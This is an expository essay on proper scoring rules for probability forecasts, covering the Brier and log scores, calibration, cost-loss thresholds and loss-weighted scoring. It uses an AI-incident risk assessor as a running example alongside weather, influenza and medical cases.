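# Loss-Sensitive and Accuracy-Only Scoring of Probability Forecasts

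## Probability forecasts, scores and losses

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely someone thinks an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults within the year. Meteorologists were writing about rain forecasts in percentages by 1920, and much of the theory of how to judge such forecasts began in meteorology. A forecast can be judged by comparing the number with what happened, or by how much people lost or saved by acting on it. The two judgments can differ when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, as when a missed storm sinks boats and a false alarm only keeps them in harbour for a day.

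Assessments of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem. Suppose an assessor examines a deployed AI model and believes there is a 2% chance that it will contribute to a serious incident within a year. She has to report a number, other people will use it to decide what to do, and after a year someone may want to grade her. A serious incident would do far more harm than a needless precaution. It is not obvious whether this difference in harm should change the number she reports, the way she is graded, both or neither.

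### Scoring a stated probability

Let p be the assessor's belief and q the probability she reports. The outcome y is 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it does not. A report is plain if q = p. A scoring rule turns q and y into a number, and here a lower number is better.

The best-known scoring rule comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were tempted to play the system, because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to. For a yes/no event the modern form of his rule is

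(q − y)²

which is the squared distance between the report and the outcome. If the assessor reports 2% and no incident occurs, she scores (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004. If an incident does occur, she scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604, close to the worst possible score of 1. Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its values are twice as large. His own illustration used ten rain forecasts, which on today's scale averaged 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had put down 30% every time would have averaged 0.21.

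The other common rule, the log score, equals −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. A report of 2% scores about 0.02 in a year without an incident and about 3.9 in a year with one. The two rules diverge at extreme probabilities. If an assessor reports 0% and an incident occurs, her Brier score is 1 but her log score is infinite.

Which number should she report if she wants the best score she can expect? By her own lights the incident has probability p, so her expected Brier score is

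p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so she gets the best expected score only by reporting p. With p = 0.02, that score is 0.0196. Exaggerating the probability to 10% worsens it to 0.0260, while playing it down to 0% worsens it only slightly, to 0.0200.

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, define a scoring rule as proper if nobody can improve their expected score by reporting something other than their belief, and strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse. The log score, like Brier's, is strictly proper. Accuracy-only scoring here means scoring by a general-purpose proper rule, such as Brier's or the log score, without regard to what any particular user stands to lose.

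The linear score |q − y| is an even simpler measure of closeness, but it is not proper. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which for p = 0.02 is 0.02 + 0.96q. This is smallest at q = 0, so an assessor graded this way should report that an incident is impossible, even though she does not believe it. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the linear score always favours moving the report to 0 or 1, except when the belief is exactly one half.

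They also derive a condition that one can check for any smooth rule. Write S₀(q) for the penalty when nothing happens and S₁(q) for the penalty when the event occurs. The expected score is (1 − p)S₀(q) + pS₁(q), and its slope has to be zero at q = p whatever p is. That requires

S₀′(q) / S₁′(q) = −q / (1 − q).

The two slopes are 2q and −2(1 − q) for Brier's rule and 1/(1 − q) and −1/q for the log score, so both rules satisfy the condition. The linear score fails it because the ratio of its slopes is −1 for every q. The condition does not require the two penalties to mirror each other, so a proper rule can treat misses and false alarms differently.

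### Calibration

A strictly proper score gives the assessor a reason to report what she believes, but her belief may still be wrong. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether it is, because a year without an incident is likely whether the probability is 0.2%, 2% or 10%. For this reason, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, meteorologists who maintain a guide to verification methods, recommends scoring a set of forecasts.

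Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events that she gives 10% happen about 10% of the time. To check this, one sorts a set of forecasts into bins (0–5%, 5–15% and so on) and computes how often the event occurred in each. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts. It rained about 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, and half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasters could evidently tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but their highest probabilities were much too high, and Brier suggested that they adjust the scale.

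Accuracy requires more than calibration. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day will be well calibrated but will never distinguish one day from another. Brier noted that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are unless one also knows how often the forecaster gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, and his score depends on both.

The check also needs many forecasts when events are rare. If the assessor makes a hundred independent forecasts of 2%, and the true probability is 2% each time, the expected number of incidents is two, but there is still about a 13% chance of seeing none.

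### What a forecast is worth to someone who acts on it

So far nobody has done anything with the number. To say what a forecast costs or saves, one needs a loss function, a rule that states the cost of each combination of report or action and outcome. The simplest useful one is the cost-loss model. A reader of the forecast can take a precaution, which costs C whether or not the event happens. If the reader does not take it, the cost is L when the event happens and nothing when it does not. Skipping the precaution therefore has an expected cost of pL, and the precaution pays when pL is greater than C, that is, when

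p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the reader's decision threshold. Two readers of the assessor's report, One and Two, would pay the same price C for a precaution but have different amounts L at stake.

| Reader | Cost of the precaution | Loss it averts | Decision threshold | Expected loss without it, at 2% | Better choice at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 100 | 1% | 2.0 | Take it |
| Two | 1 | 20 | 5% | 0.4 | Do without |

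One and Two agree about how likely an incident is, but they are both right to act differently because their thresholds differ. The assessor only needs to give them a probability to compare with their own thresholds, and doesn't need to know anything about their finances.

The model is crude, since it assumes that the precaution works completely, that an incident always costs a given reader the same amount, and that the reader cares only about the expected cost. But it shows that a forecast's usefulness depends on C/L, so no single figure can measure it. The Joint Working Group's guide therefore plots a forecasting system's economic value as a curve against C/L.

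### Consistency, quality and value

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three senses in which a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happened, which calibration and the Brier and log scores measure. Value is the benefit, economic or other, that decision makers get from using the forecasts.

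Outsiders can measure the quality of forecasts from the record, and their value too if they know the users' costs. Consistency is harder to measure because the record contains reports and outcomes but not the forecasters' beliefs. Brooks and Doswell (1996), who used Murphy's scheme in their own verification work, wrote that they could not say anything about consistency.

Quality and value often go together, but not always. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which will be accurate but of little use. A model that puts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots would do badly on most standard measures, but it could be very valuable to the forecaster writing the public bulletin.

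Suppose that the right probability for the two readers' event is 2%, and compare two mistaken reports, 0.9% and 4.9%. The expected Brier score exceeds its minimum by 0.011², or about 0.0001, for the first report and by 0.029², or about 0.0008, for the second, which is about seven times as much. The report of 0.9% is therefore the better one on quality. But it falls below One's threshold, so One skips the precaution and faces an expected loss of 2 that a payment of 1 would have removed. The report of 4.9% changes nobody's decision and adds to nobody's expected loss. An error matters to a reader only if it moves the reported probability across that reader's threshold, and the Brier score does not take One's and Two's thresholds into account.

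### Hedging

Meteorologists call a failure of consistency "hedging", which is confusing because in ordinary English to hedge is to avoid committing oneself, or to bet on both sides. Wilson and Ebert contrast this ordinary meaning with the definition that Murphy and Edward Epstein introduced in 1967, under which a forecaster hedges whenever her forecast differs from her judgement. For example, someone who believes an event has a 50% chance but forecasts 20% to improve her score has hedged.

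The everyday and meteorological senses of "hedging" can conflict. An assessor who writes "2%" rather than "there will be no incident" is hedging in the everyday sense. In the meteorologists' sense, she would be hedging if she wrote the flat denial, because she does not believe it. Murphy called ignoring uncertainty, as such a denial does, "an extreme form of inconsistency", in a passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*. Below, "hedging" has only the meteorologists' meaning.

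In *Playing the score*, Jolliffe compares two plausible statements about hedging from Murphy and Epstein's paper. The first is that a meteorologist should not hedge, because her probabilities should express her true beliefs. The second is that a meteorologist whose superiors evaluate her with a particular scoring system can be expected to hedge, and should, to get the best score. Jolliffe recommends using only scores that do not reward hedging. Under a strictly proper score, a meteorologist follows both pieces of advice by reporting her true beliefs.

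This removes one motive for hedging but leaves others. The assessor may care about more than her score: she may fear blame for a missed incident, or want to make sure readers take precautions. Some meteorologists have defended deliberate overstatement for the second reason. The Joint Working Group's guide says that when a missed event is very costly, as with fog at airports, overforecasting it may be justified despite the false alarms. Because squared-error scores penalise such forecasts harshly, the guide suggests that the hit rate, the share of actual events that the forecaster predicted, may be more useful. But it also warns that a forecaster can improve her hit rate artificially by forecasting "yes" more often. A forecaster who predicts fog every day will have a perfect hit rate. Replacing the accuracy score with the hit rate therefore counts misses but ignores false alarms, which also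 cause losses.

### Where the losses come in

Unequal losses can enter the airport example through the score, the reported number or the decision. These cases are worth keeping separate because they lead to different evaluations of the assessor's 2%.

Whoever grades the assessor can include the losses in the score without giving her a reason to misreport her belief. Dawid and Musio show that virtually any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule, in which the forecaster's penalty is the loss a reader would suffer by acting on the report as if it were true. The rule may not be strictly proper, however. If the assessor's score were only One's loss, a report of 90% would do as well as a report of 2%, because One takes the precaution either way. A loss-weighted score is a proper rule that puts more weight on the errors that matter most to stated decisions.

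The assessor can also adjust the probability she reports to account for the losses. She believes the probability of an incident is 2% but reports 6%, because a missed incident would be so much worse than a false alarm. This is a loss-adjusted report, which meteorologists would call a hedge. One would have taken the precaution at 2% anyway. Two, whose threshold is 5%, now pays 1 to avert an expected loss of 0.4. Two cannot recover the original 2% without knowing that the assessor adjusted it and by how much.

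Alternatively, the readers can account for their losses when they decide. The assessor writes 2%, and One and Two each compare it with their own C/L. One buys the precaution and Two does not, each using costs they know better than she does. If she keeps reporting this way, anyone can later compare her stated probabilities with the frequency of incidents without first subtracting an allowance for somebody's losses.

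## The cost assumptions inside accuracy scores

The Brier score and the log score both make assumptions about losses, even though neither C nor L appears in their formulas. Each score can be written as a weighted sum of the losses of readers with different decision thresholds, and the two scores differ only in how much weight they give to each threshold. A grader who picks the Brier score is therefore also choosing how much each reader's losses count, usually without meaning to.

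### The loss at one threshold

Take a reader from the cost-loss model and measure everything in units of the loss L. The precaution then costs c = C/L, a missed event costs 1, and the reader's threshold is c. If the reader takes the precaution and nothing happens, the c is wasted. If the event happens without it, the avoidable part of the cost is only 1 − c, because even someone who had known what was coming would have paid c. For a report q, the threshold loss is therefore

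- c if q > c and nothing happens,
- 1 − c if q ≤ c and the event happens,
- 0 otherwise.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim call this the avoidable expense in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). For Reader One, whose threshold is 1%, a missed incident has a weight of 0.99 and a needless precaution has a weight of 0.01. The two errors have equal weight only for a reader whose threshold is 50%.

If the right probability is p, the expected threshold loss is c(1 − p) with the precaution and (1 − c)p without it. A report that puts the reader on the wrong side of the threshold therefore adds the difference, |p − c|, to the expected loss. Like any score made up of one reader's losses, the threshold loss is proper but not strictly proper.

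### Adding up the thresholds

Now suppose that the assessor has readers at every threshold from 0 to 1, spread evenly. She reports q and nothing happens. Every reader with a threshold below q has wasted c, and these losses add up to

∫₀^q c dc = q²/2.

If the event happens instead, every reader with a threshold of q or more has gone without the precaution, and their losses add up to

∫_q¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2.

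Doubling these gives q² for a quiet year and (1 − q)² for a year with an incident, which is the Brier score. If the assessor reports 2% and the year is quiet, she scores 0.0004, which is twice the total waste of the readers with thresholds below 2%. If there is an incident, she scores 0.9604, which comes from the readers with higher thresholds.

This is an odd group of readers for her forecast. Half of them would not take a precaution until an incident was more likely than not, and only one in twenty would take one at a probability below 5%. Those thresholds may be reasonable for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. But if an incident would do far more harm than the precaution, the Brier score gives most of its weight to thresholds that her actual readers probably don't have.

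The log score comes from the same threshold losses with the weight 1/(c(1 − c)):

∫₀^q c/(c(1 − c)) dc = −ln(1 − q) if the event does not happen,
∫_q¹ (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = −ln q if the event happens.

The log score gives about 25 times as much weight to a threshold of 1% as to one of 50%. Of its weight on thresholds between 1% and 99%, about 18% lies between 1% and 5%, compared with 4% for the Brier score. As a result, the log score penalizes a forecast that is too low differently from one that is too high by the same amount. If the right probability is 2%, a report of 1% worsens the expected log score by 0.0039 and a report of 3% by 0.0019, while either report worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0001. Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, cites Leonard Savage's 1971 result that squared error, which the Brier score uses, is the only symmetric score among the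 infinitely many for which the mean is the best forecast.

Many evaluations in machine learning turn each probability into a yes or a no and count the share of correct answers instead of using a proper score. With the usual cutoff of 50%, this is equivalent to the threshold loss for c = 1/2, so it assumes that a missed event and a false alarm are equally bad. It also gives the same credit to a report of 2% as to one of 49%. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences evaluated yes/no classifiers. More than half of those at the machine-learning conference ICML and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, reported accuracy in this sense. Proper scores appeared in fewer than 15%.

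### Every proper score weights the thresholds

The Brier and log scores are two cases of a general result. Write ℓ_c(q, y) for the threshold loss. Under mild regularity conditions, every proper score for a yes/no event has the form

S(q, y) = ∫₀¹ ℓ_c(q, y) w(c) dc,

where the weight w(c) is never negative, apart from a term that does not depend on the report. Flores and colleagues trace the integral to Emir Shuford and colleagues in 1966, and its reading as a collection of decisions with different costs to Mark Schervish in 1989. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, treat these threshold losses as the "primitive" losses from which one builds all the others.

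The derivatives of a smooth score give its weight, w(q). If S₀(q) is the penalty when nothing happens, then S₀′(q) = q·w(q), because raising the report slightly past q makes each reader at that threshold waste q. Similarly, S₁′(q) = −(1 − q)·w(q). Dividing the first derivative by the second gives −q/(1 − q), which is the condition for a proper score that Jolliffe and Stephenson derived. The weight cancels, so the grader is free to choose it.

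Conversely, any non-negative weight gives a proper score, because the honest report minimises the expected loss at every threshold and therefore minimises any weighted sum of those losses. If every interval of thresholds has some weight, the score is strictly proper, because any dishonest report would lead some readers to make the wrong decision given the assessor's own probability. A grader can thus make misses count for much more than false alarms without giving the assessor a reason to exaggerate. She would expect an exaggerated report only to lead readers to take precautions that are not worth their cost.

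The decision can involve more than two actions. Raeth and Ludwig (2025) note in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* that any bounded cost function gives a proper score in the same way. Suppose an incident costs a company 100. It can do nothing, pay 2 for monitoring that halves the damage, or pay 12 to withdraw the model and avoid the damage. If the probability of an incident is p, the expected costs are 100p, 2 + 50p and 12, so monitoring becomes worthwhile at 4% and withdrawal at 20%. Grading the assessor by this company's costs puts all the weight on those two thresholds, so reports of 5% and 19% would score the same.

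### Choosing the weights

A convenient set of weights is the beta family,

w(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score, apart from a constant factor, and letting both go to 0 gives the log score. If α is smaller than β, low thresholds get more weight. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses the family to score language-model agents' running estimates of their chance of completing a task. It reports α = 2, β = 4 as an asymmetric alternative to the Brier and log scores. The weight for that choice peaks at a threshold of 25% and is less than a tenth as large at 1%, so it would be a poor choice for the assessor's incident, even though it favours the lower half of the scale.

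The weight (1 − c)/c, at the edge of the family with α = 0 and β = 2, suits her case better. The penalties become

q − q²/2 if nothing happens,
−ln q + 2q − q²/2 − 3/2 if the event happens.

An assessor who believes 2% then has an expected score of 0.068 if she reports 2%, 0.072 if she reports 1%, and 0.086 if she reports 6%. She would therefore worsen her expected score by raising her report to allow for the harm of an incident.

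Robert Winkler proposed another kind of asymmetric rule in 1994. The grader picks a baseline probability b, such as the long-run frequency of the event. Turned round so that lower is better, the quadratic version of his rule is

[(q − y)² − (b − y)²] / b² if q < b,
[(q − y)² − (b − y)²] / (1 − b)² if q ≥ b.

Under Winkler's rule, a forecaster who always repeats the baseline b scores 0, and one who is certain and right scores −1, whether or not the event happens. The rule is strictly proper, and it gives thresholds below the baseline a weight of 2/b² and thresholds above it a weight of 2/(1 − b)². With a baseline of 2%, each threshold below 2% gets 2,401 times the weight of one above it. Winkler wanted to reward skill relative to a baseline, and the formula doesn't include anyone's costs, so whether its weights suit a given reader is partly luck.

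David Johnstone, Victor Richmond Jose and Winkler later proposed tailored scores, which start from the user's own decision problem. For Readers One and Two together, such a score would have weight only at their thresholds, 1% and 5%. If the grader adds up money, One's threshold would count five times as much as Two's, because One has 100 at stake and Two has 20.

### Two forecasters who change places

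The choice of weights can determine which forecaster scores better. Suppose two kinds of question are equally common and have true risks of 2% and 60%. Forecaster A reports 0.5% and 60%, and Forecaster B reports 2% and 50%. Each forecaster is exactly right about one kind and wrong about the other. The table shows how much each forecaster's expected score exceeds the best possible one, averaged over the two kinds of question.

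| Measure | A | B | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0001 | 0.005 | A |
| Log score (nats) | 0.006 | 0.010 | A |
| Score with weight (1 − c)/c | 0.006 | 0.002 | B |
| Winkler's quadratic rule, baseline 2% | 0.281 | 0.005 | B |
| Reader One's money (C = 1, L = 100) | 0.5 | 0 | B |

A beats B by a wide margin on the Brier score and a smaller one on the log score. But Reader One, acting on A's forecast of 0.5%, skips a precaution that is worth taking at 2%. B's forecasts never lead Reader One to the wrong decision, because 50% and 60% are both far above Reader One's threshold.

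A's mistake matters only to readers with thresholds between 0.5% and 2%, and B's only to readers with thresholds between 50% and 60%. Everyone else can use either forecaster. A gets the better Brier score because B's range of thresholds is wider and B's errors within it are larger. A reader who has 100 at stake and would pay 55 for a precaution loses an average of 2.5 per question by following B, which is more than One loses by following A. If such readers are as common as One, A is the more useful forecaster. But such readers are hard to imagine when the event is a serious AI incident and precautions are cheap compared with the damage.

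A grader can avoid choosing weights by plotting each forecaster's average threshold loss against c, in what forecast researchers call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. The curves of A and B cross, so their ranking depends on the weights.

### When the choice of score makes no difference

The crossing occurs because A and B are both miscalibrated. Suppose instead that one forecaster cannot tell the two kinds of question apart and always reports the average risk, 31%, while a second can and reports 2% and 60%. Both are calibrated, but the second has all of the first's information and more. Every reader, whatever their threshold, does at least as well by following the second forecaster, so the choice of proper score cannot reverse their ranking.

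Patton proves a general version of this for forecasts of means, quantiles and whole distributions. All suitable scores rank two forecasters the same way if three conditions hold. One forecaster must have all the information the other has, the models must be correctly specified (able to represent the true relation between the information and the outcome), and their parameters must be free of estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score.

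Real forecasters seldom meet these conditions. Experts have different private information, and every fitted model has some estimation error. Patton compared inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with those from the University of Michigan's consumer survey. The professionals did slightly better on squared error, but the consumers did better under a score that penalised errors in one direction more heavily. He concludes that whoever asks forecasters for a mean or a probability should also tell them the exact scoring rule in advance.

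The score matters for fitting a model as well as for judging one. In *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2016) compared the results of estimating a model by minimising different proper scores. All the scores give the same answer when the model is correctly specified and there is enough data, but when it is misspecified, the choice of score typically favours some decision makers over others, except under restrictive symmetry conditions.

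Suppose an analyst's model always gives high-risk questions five times the probability of low-risk ones. The true risks are 60% and 2%, a ratio of 30, so the model cannot be right about both. If it is fitted with the Brier score, it gives about 11.6% for low-risk questions and 58% for high-risk ones. Reader Two, whose threshold is 5%, then takes a needless precaution on every low-risk question. If the model is fitted with a score that counts only thresholds between 1% and 5%, it gives 2% and 10%. Readers One and Two now act correctly on both kinds of question, but a reader with a threshold of 30% sees 10% and does nothing about a 60% risk. A proper score removes the incentive to misreport a belief, but a flawed model fitted with one can still serve some readers better than others.

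### Tests of forecast skill against decision value

Several recent papers have looked for such reversals outside constructed examples. Raeth and Ludwig compared the numerical ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model, over Europe for 2021. Each model generated 50 possible weather outcomes for up to 15 days ahead. The standard measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which for temperature adds up the Brier scores for the event that the temperature falls below a threshold, over all thresholds. The two models had about the same score for temperature forecasts 15 days ahead.

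Raeth and Ludwig then simulated growers deciding whether to protect their plants from frost. They varied the temperature at which the plants die and the cost of failing to protect them relative to protecting them needlessly. At 15 days, growers of hardy plants had costs up to 15% lower with the machine-learning model than with the numerical one, while growers of frost-sensitive plants had costs up to 11% higher. The pattern was similar but weaker for heat protection. For wind farms deciding how much power to promise, the two models led to similar costs. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the wind decision depends on the whole range of forecasts, as the standard score does. The forecasts were real, but they invented the costs because they found no published cost functions for weather decisions. They also checked the two models against different reconstructions of the weather, so the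 models were not tested on quite the same terms.

Influenza forecasts showed a larger reversal, but on much less evidence. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026) tested models from FluSight, a forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In their setup, a health authority decides early in each season whether to prepare for a severe one. They calculated how much the authority would save by following a model instead of the historical frequency of severe seasons, as a share of what perfect foresight would save. Averaged over cost-loss ratios from 5% to 95%, a model called CU-BMA came first with 0.47, followed by a purely historical model with 0.06. All the others had negative averages. Yet in the challenge's own evaluation, which used a modified log score, CU-BMA had ranked second to last among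 the models considered and the historical model last.

The data covered seven seasons, and only one was severe. CU-BMA gave that season a 54.5% chance of being severe and the other six between 1.8% and 38.5%. The ranking by value therefore depends heavily on how each model handled one season. At a cost-loss ratio of 5%, an authority that prepared every year would pay 0.05 per season in units of L. An authority whose model missed the severe season would lose at least 0.14 per season, even with perfect forecasts for the other six. The log score also covered forecasts of several features of a season, while the value score covered a single yes/no event. The study shows that the two rankings can differ greatly, but not that CU-BMA is the better model for health authorities.

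Simulations avoid the shortage of data because the true probabilities are known. Tammet and colleagues used them to study formulas for combining two probabilities into one. In one simulation, two models estimate the probability for the same question from independent evidence, and the correct rule is to multiply their odds. The researchers then used each combined probability to decide whether to send an answer for human review. When the loss from a review was half the loss from an undetected fault, four different formulas gave the same average loss to four decimal places. When it was a fifth, the loss per round was 0.165 for the correct rule and 0.182 for a mismatched one. The log score distinguished between the formulas, but accuracy at a 50% cutoff could not. The researchers also confirmed numerically that the log score is the weighted sum of threshold losses. For simple averaging, both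 calculations gave a shortfall of 0.0891 bits per round.

Averaging can also improve the Brier score and make a decision worse. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) built 1,000 small artificial worlds in which the exact probability of an event follows from the information given. They asked four language-model systems for that probability both directly and as a choice between options, and the two answers often differed. In one case the right probability was about 69%, and one system gave 84% to the direct question and 97% to the choice. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining to answer carries a loss of 0.10, a user who relies on the 84% would decline. A user who relies on the 97%, or on the 90.5% average of the two, would answer "yes", with an expected loss of about 0.31.

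If p and p′ are the two reports, averaging them improves the expected Brier score by (p − p′)²/4 compared with picking one at random. Averaging doesn't always improve the loss at a given cost of declining, because the average can fall in a worse region than one of the reports. Chen and Li tried five costs on each of the four systems, and averaging raised the mean loss in 3 of the 20 cases. In all three, however, the user would have done better by always declining. They then tried 99 costs and also found increases where both strategies beat declining, but these were small, and every confidence interval included zero. They made these comparisons after seeing the main results. Algebra shows that averaging can raise the loss, but the experiment gives little evidence that this does much harm to a user who has a sensible alternative.

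### Readers the grader does not know

These points seem to favour scoring the assessor by her readers' costs, but she may not know who her readers are. A published probability reaches people with very different stakes, some of whom will see it only years later, and companies may keep their costs secret. A score fitted to Reader One would not measure how badly forecasts mislead Reader Two. On this view, a general score is fairer because it gives some weight to everyone. It also uses more of the record than one reader's losses do.

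This is a good argument against scoring by a single threshold but a weaker one for the Brier score, because not knowing the readers' thresholds is different from believing that they are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Melissa Assel and colleagues made this objection in medicine in 2017, arguing that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. They preferred to compare models by net benefit at particular thresholds, such as 5%, 10% and 20%.

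Flores and colleagues propose a compromise in which the grader states a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b, and averages the threshold loss over that range only. The ordinary Brier formula is enough to calculate this. The grader moves any report below a up to a and any report above b down to b, computes the squared error, and subtracts the squared error that a perfect forecast would have after the same treatment. The lower limit is the probability below which the harms of acting outweigh any realistic benefit, and the upper limit is the probability above which nobody would demand more certainty before acting. When Flores and colleagues repeated the comparisons of Assel and colleagues, the restricted score ranked the models much as net benefit at a 5% threshold did.

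Their main example is tamoxifen, a drug that doctors may prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk. Authorities disagree about how high the risk should be before doctors prescribe it. The historical standard is 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%, and other writers often use 2%. Flores and colleagues compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, including a machine-learning model they had trained with an internal decision threshold of 2%. Over the full range of thresholds, this model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415, while the other three all had 0.0263. Over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it was the best, with a restricted score of 0.000545 against 0.000662 for each of the others, about 18% lower. Moderate changes to these limits did not alter the order. This is a single dataset, but the thresholds come from real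 medical guidance, so the example is more convincing than the weather study, which used invented costs.

The same method shows that B does better than A for readers with thresholds from 1% to 5%. A's report of 0.5% counts as 1%, and every report of 50% or 60% counts as 5%. B then has no excess loss, while A's excess loss averages 0.00005.

But someone has to choose the range, and a grader who chooses it after seeing the forecasts can determine which forecaster wins. Patton's advice to announce the score beforehand therefore matters even more here. The restricted score also gives no protection to readers outside the range. And it is proper but not strictly proper, because an assessor who believes 60% would expect the same score from reporting 5% or 100% instead.

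Adding a small share of the ordinary Brier score would restore the strict incentive. With a thousandth of it added, reporting 100% instead of 60% worsens the expected score by 0.00016, and B is still well ahead of A. The share has to stay small because B's error at 60% is so large on the Brier scale. With a hundredth added, the two forecasters are almost level again, at about 0.000051 for A and 0.000050 for B.

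## How an unequal loss changes the reported probability

A grader who thinks a missed incident is much worse than a false alarm may try something simpler than weighting thresholds, such as multiplying the Brier score by ten when the event happens. The assessor then gets her best expected score by reporting a probability different from the one she believes.

### Weighting errors by the outcome

Suppose the grader multiplies the squared error by a if the event happens and by b if it does not. An assessor who believes p and reports q expects a score of

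ap(1 − q)² + b(1 − p)q².

The slope of this expression is −2ap(1 − q) + 2b(1 − p)q, which is zero at

q = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

The log score leads to the same report. Its weighted expectation is −ap ln q − b(1 − p) ln(1 − q), with slope −ap/q + b(1 − p)/(1 − q), and this is zero at the same q. The result is simpler in odds:

q/(1 − q) = (a/b) × p/(1 − p).

An assessor minimizes her expected loss by multiplying her odds of the event by the ratio of the weights. If she believes the probability is 2%, her odds are 2 to 98. With weights of 10 to 1, her best report has odds of 20 to 98, or about 17%. Her expected weighted squared error is 0.166 if she reports 17% and 0.192 if she reports 2%, so reporting her actual belief raises her expected error by about 16%.

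*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) proves that this result extends to every strictly proper score. If a grader multiplies such a score by a weight that depends only on the outcome, the best forecast comes from multiplying the forecaster's probability of each outcome by its weight, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. For the assessor, 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the best forecast is 0.20/1.18, which is again 17%.

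| Belief | Best report at 2 to 1 | At 10 to 1 | At 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 17% | 67% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

When misses have the larger weight, small probabilities rise almost in proportion to the ratio of the weights, while large ones end up close together near 100%. If false alarms have the larger weight, the reported probability falls instead. For example, when false alarms count 10 times as much as misses, the best report for a 2% belief is about 0.2%.

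Counting misses ten times distorts the report, although weighting the thresholds did not, because a reader's threshold already reflects how serious a missed event is relative to a needless precaution. For Reader Two, whose threshold is 5%, a missed event outweighs a needless precaution by 19 to 1. Counting misses ten times raises that ratio to 190 to 1. The assessor's best report now leads Two to take the precaution whenever the assessor believes the risk is above about 0.5%, although the precaution is worth its cost to Two only above 5%. Weighting the thresholds changes how much Two's losses count compared with other readers' losses, but it does not change the 19 to 1 ratio.

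### Recovering the belief

A reader who knows the weights can undo the adjustment:

p = bq / (bq + a(1 − q)).

A reader who sees a report of 17% and knows the loss weights are 10 to 1 can work out that the forecaster's belief is 2%. Without the weights, the reader can't recover the belief, because the same report could come from a belief of 17% (weights of 1 to 1), 3.9% (5 to 1), 2% (10 to 1) or 0.2% (100 to 1).

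Partial knowledge of the ratio can be enough for a particular decision. If Two knows only that the ratio was between 5 and 20, the belief behind a report of 17% lies between 1.0% and 3.9%. That whole range is below Two's threshold of 5%, so Two can skip the precaution. A reader with a threshold of 2% could not tell whether to take it, because the belief could be above or below 2%.

A long record would help only if the assessor had used the same ratio throughout. If events she gives 17% happen 2% of the time, she may have believed 2% and adjusted, or believed 17% and been badly wrong, and we can't tell which from the outcomes alone. Two assessors with the same belief but different weights also appear to disagree about the facts. If both believe 2%, one who uses 2 to 1 reports 3.9% and one who uses 10 to 1 reports 17%. The average of the two reports matches neither their shared belief nor either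 set of weights.

All this assumes that the assessor followed the formula. The loss-adjusted report of 6% in the earlier example corresponds to a ratio of about 3.1 to 1. But an assessor who raises 2% to 6% "to be on the safe side" has probably never chosen a ratio, so she could not tell readers how to undo the adjustment.

### When the report becomes a decision

Weighted absolute error has a more drastic effect. The penalty is a(1 − q) if the event happens and bq if it does not, so the expected penalty is

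ap + q[b(1 − p) − ap].

The expected penalty is a straight line in q, so the best report is at one end of the scale. That report is 100% if ap is greater than b(1 − p), and 0% if ap is smaller. If a = 99, b = 1 and the assessor's belief p is 2%, then ap is 1.98 and b(1 − p) is 0.98, so her best report is 100%. Her expected penalty for that report is 0.98, compared with 1.96 for an honest report of 2%.

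The report switches at p = b/(a + b), which is 1% for weights of 99 to 1. This is also Reader One's threshold, because a missed event is 99 times as bad for One as a needless precaution. The assessor is in effect telling One whether to take the precaution. That advice may be useful, but writing it as 100% is misleading. Beliefs of 1.1% and 90% produce the same report, so no reader can recover the belief, even knowing the exact weights.

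The linear score is the special case with equal weights, where the switch comes at 50%. Penalising misses more heavily moves the switching point but does not fix the score.

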